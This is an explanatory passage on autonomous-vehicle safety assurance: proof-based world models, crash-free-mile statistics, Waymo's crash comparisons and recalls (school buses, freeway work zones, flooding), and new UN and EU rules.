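For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification as a rulebook, a set of rules ranked by priority. The world model would describe a set of traffic scenarios, including the weather, the other road users and the rest of the car. A backup system would guarantee compliance with a shorter list of rules under weaker assumptions, and monitors would check during the drive whether the assumptions still hold.

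### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues raise it themselves and give several replies.

Their first reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in reality over n steps with probability at least

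(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that acts ten times a second, keeping this above 99.9% for an hour requires ε to be below about one in 36 million. To establish that with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 hours of similar driving in which the model was never wrong. The proof therefore still depends on road experience, although a large fleet could log that many hours quickly.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that such plans can work only if the world is predictable enough to model. This argument is more convincing for a system that plans far ahead than for a cruise controller, which can react well to a driver whose next move nobody could predict.

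Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Road tests, for instance, rely on future conditions resembling past ones.

For human behaviour, they recommend listing a set of possible actions and checking the specification for each, without trying to predict which one a person will choose. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this by assuming a maximum braking rate for the car in front. They also consider building models from the laws of physics, but accept that even a perfect physical theory would need data on the starting conditions, such as how worn a particular car's tyres are.

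As of 2026, the proofs for learned controllers in vehicles and robots cover a safety filter, a single manoeuvre or a small simulated task. Nobody has proved that a complete driverless car is safe in a model of a whole city. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the proof-writing. That would strengthen the verifier, but engineers would still have to find out the physical facts a proof depends on, such as how much grip the road has.

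### How many miles are enough

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the simplest alternative to a proof. If a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The word "probably" is important here. If a car fails at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of no failure in n miles is

e^(−rn)

At one failure per million miles, a car has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one, so the test gives only 63% confidence that the true rate is lower. For 95% confidence, the chance of such luck has to be 5%, which gives an upper bound of

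r ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to road deaths in 2016. A fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate they used. By the same method, one death during the test raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

Waymo has almost reached the first of these distances. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars. One was a collision of at least five vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo in Arizona. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either.

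If both crashes count, the upper bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the human figure, and if neither counts, it is 1.1. Excluding them would be unfair because the human figure includes deaths regardless of fault. Including them is also slightly unfair, because a collision between two human drivers counts as one crash over the miles of both cars, while a fleet's crash counts over the fleet's miles alone. The record is therefore too short to show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers.

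Waymo's cars have driven far enough to compare their rate of less severe crashes with that of human drivers. Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while its cars had about 3. Even at 8.8 crashes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a count of 3, the rate would be 85% below the human one.

Other studies use different data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues covering Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, describes its own count in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

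| Study | Driverless miles | Injuries, compared with human drivers | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer crashes | 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer claims | 88% fewer property-damage claims |
| IIHS | about 50 million | 81% fewer crashes | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to police |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer crashes | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

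The agreement on injuries is good evidence of a real difference, but all four studies cover one company's cars and rely on the mileage it publishes. The IIHS researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because none of them publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage data but cannot show whether crashes are rare.

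The size of the difference depends on which crashes researchers count and which drivers they use for comparison. In San Francisco, the IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures also cover different years. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which can raise the benchmark because busier districts usually have more crashes.

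Most of the improvement comes from crashes that a careful driver can prevent. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the human benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, against a prediction of 169. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

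Raw crash counts can mislead in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company also put many more cars on the road. Of the 186 reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo car was standing still.

### What a software update or a new city does to the record

The 3/n bound assumes that all n miles come from the same system in the same conditions, but Waymo's miles come from many software versions. Its total rose from 170.7 million at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, or about 3.9 million miles a week. At that rate, a version that runs on the whole fleet for six weeks covers about 23 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the death rate is below about 13 per 100 million miles, which is 12 times the human average.

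A company can detect a bad update much sooner from common injuries. Waymo's fleet usually has two or three injury crashes a week. If an update made the cars only as safe as average human drivers, there would be about 15 a week, and the company would notice within a week or two. An update that affects only a rare situation could go unnoticed for much longer.

This happened with a software version that Waymo released on 20 August 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the new version changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus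 still had its stop arm out. Tens of millions of miles with earlier versions did not reveal the problem, because it arose only when the new predictions were combined with the old feature.

Driving conditions change in a new city even if the software stays the same. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury or death. Waymo presents this as a 100% reduction, but at the local human benchmark rate, only 1.9 such crashes would be expected over that distance, and average drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. A stronger conclusion about Atlanta requires assuming that the record from Phoenix or Los Angeles carries over. That assumption would be weak for a city with regular snow, because none of the cities in the data gets much snow.

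A safety record from surface streets can fail to carry over to freeways in the same cities. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and freeway construction zones caused problems that had not appeared on surface streets. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and attributes the behaviour to failing to recognise the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

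Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways. In November, after further incidents, California barred its cars from freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

The seven cars on 18 May also illustrate how cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. If failures come in groups of seven, n miles without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 21/n, not 3/n.

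### Safety cases and the new UN rules

A safety case can combine a proof or a driving record with other evidence. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car never runs past a stop line. The barrier proof supports this claim if the car can brake at 6 m/s². That assumption then becomes a separate claim, which needs evidence such as brake tests, tyre inspections and a rule that keeps the car off icy roads. If the car relies on a monitor to detect ice, the manufacturer also has to show how often the monitor misses it.

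Waymo uses its safety case to decide, before release, whether a software version is safe enough. It later uses the crash statistics from its driving record to check whether that process works.

International rules now follow a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties. Manufacturers need a safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system and is checked by outside auditors. They must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The vehicles must record safety data, and manufacturers must monitor and report their performance on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed global technical regulation, adds that manufacturers must write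 a full safety case and test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

A proof can be part of the evidence, but the rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Auditors judge this from the whole argument, and two competent auditors could disagree.

The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a stricter standard than most crash statistics use, since the average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo compares its cars in simulated conflicts with a model of a sober, attentive driver. It cannot make the same comparison with crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

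For unforeseen conditions, the duty to monitor and report matters most. One of Waymo's November recalls, for example, involved a car that was following an officer's hand signals at an intersection. Something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A company that learns of such a case can add it to the tests and update every vehicle, but only after at least one car has encountered it.

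The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which covers robots, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour develops through machine learning, whereas manufacturers can assess much other machinery themselves. This may give robot makers a reason to put the safety function in a conventional filter or backup controller and to use learning only in the policy it supervises.

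### A flooded road and a school bus

Two Waymo recalls show what different kinds of evidence can miss. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio during severe weather. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

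Slowing down is a sensible response to most hazards because it gives the car more time and makes a collision less severe, but a car that slows without stopping still enters the deep water ahead of it. If the wet road allowed braking at 4 m/s², a car at 40 mph could have stopped within 40 m, so it could have obeyed a rule against entering deep water if it had detected the water from further away.

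It is hard to specify in a proof which water the rule covers, because cameras and laser sensors detect the surface, and a few centimetres of water can look much like half a metre. Without an upper bound on the depth, a worst-case shield would have to stop the car at every large puddle, and a stationary car on a fast road is a hazard. A proof whose world model left out flooding would not have applied to this road.

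The driving record was no better a guide, although Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles by then. The relevant number is how many flooded fast roads they had approached. If they had approached ten and handled them all correctly, the chance of failure on the next one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. This works like the small operating regions for following distances. Waymo has to predict where and when floods are likely instead of determining how deep the water is, which is harder. The approach still depends on the forecast and the map being right. Waymo was developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

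The school-bus recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, involved no such gap in knowledge. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus shows its stop signals, and engineers can write that as a formula as easily as the rules for the water tank. The remedy gave staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of the way. A rulebook with ranked rules, of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose, would make that priority explicit and let a verifier check it.

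Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, because the cars could break the law repeatedly near children without affecting the injury rate. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

Waymo uses reinforcement learning among other training methods, but neither recall report mentions it. The flood report leaves the cause field blank, and the school-bus report attributes the behaviour to the change in predictions. There is no evidence that a reward function or a learned policy caused either failure.

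Even a correct rule can fail if it relies on wrong information. On 12 January 2026, after the school-bus update, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, the car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. A shield that relied on the same answer would also have let the car pass.

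Monitoring in service revealed both problems, but the responses took very different amounts of time. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood. The first known school-bus violation dates from 22 September 2025, and the updated software reached the whole fleet by 17 November. On 9 November 2026, the US regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether that update was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the update, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.
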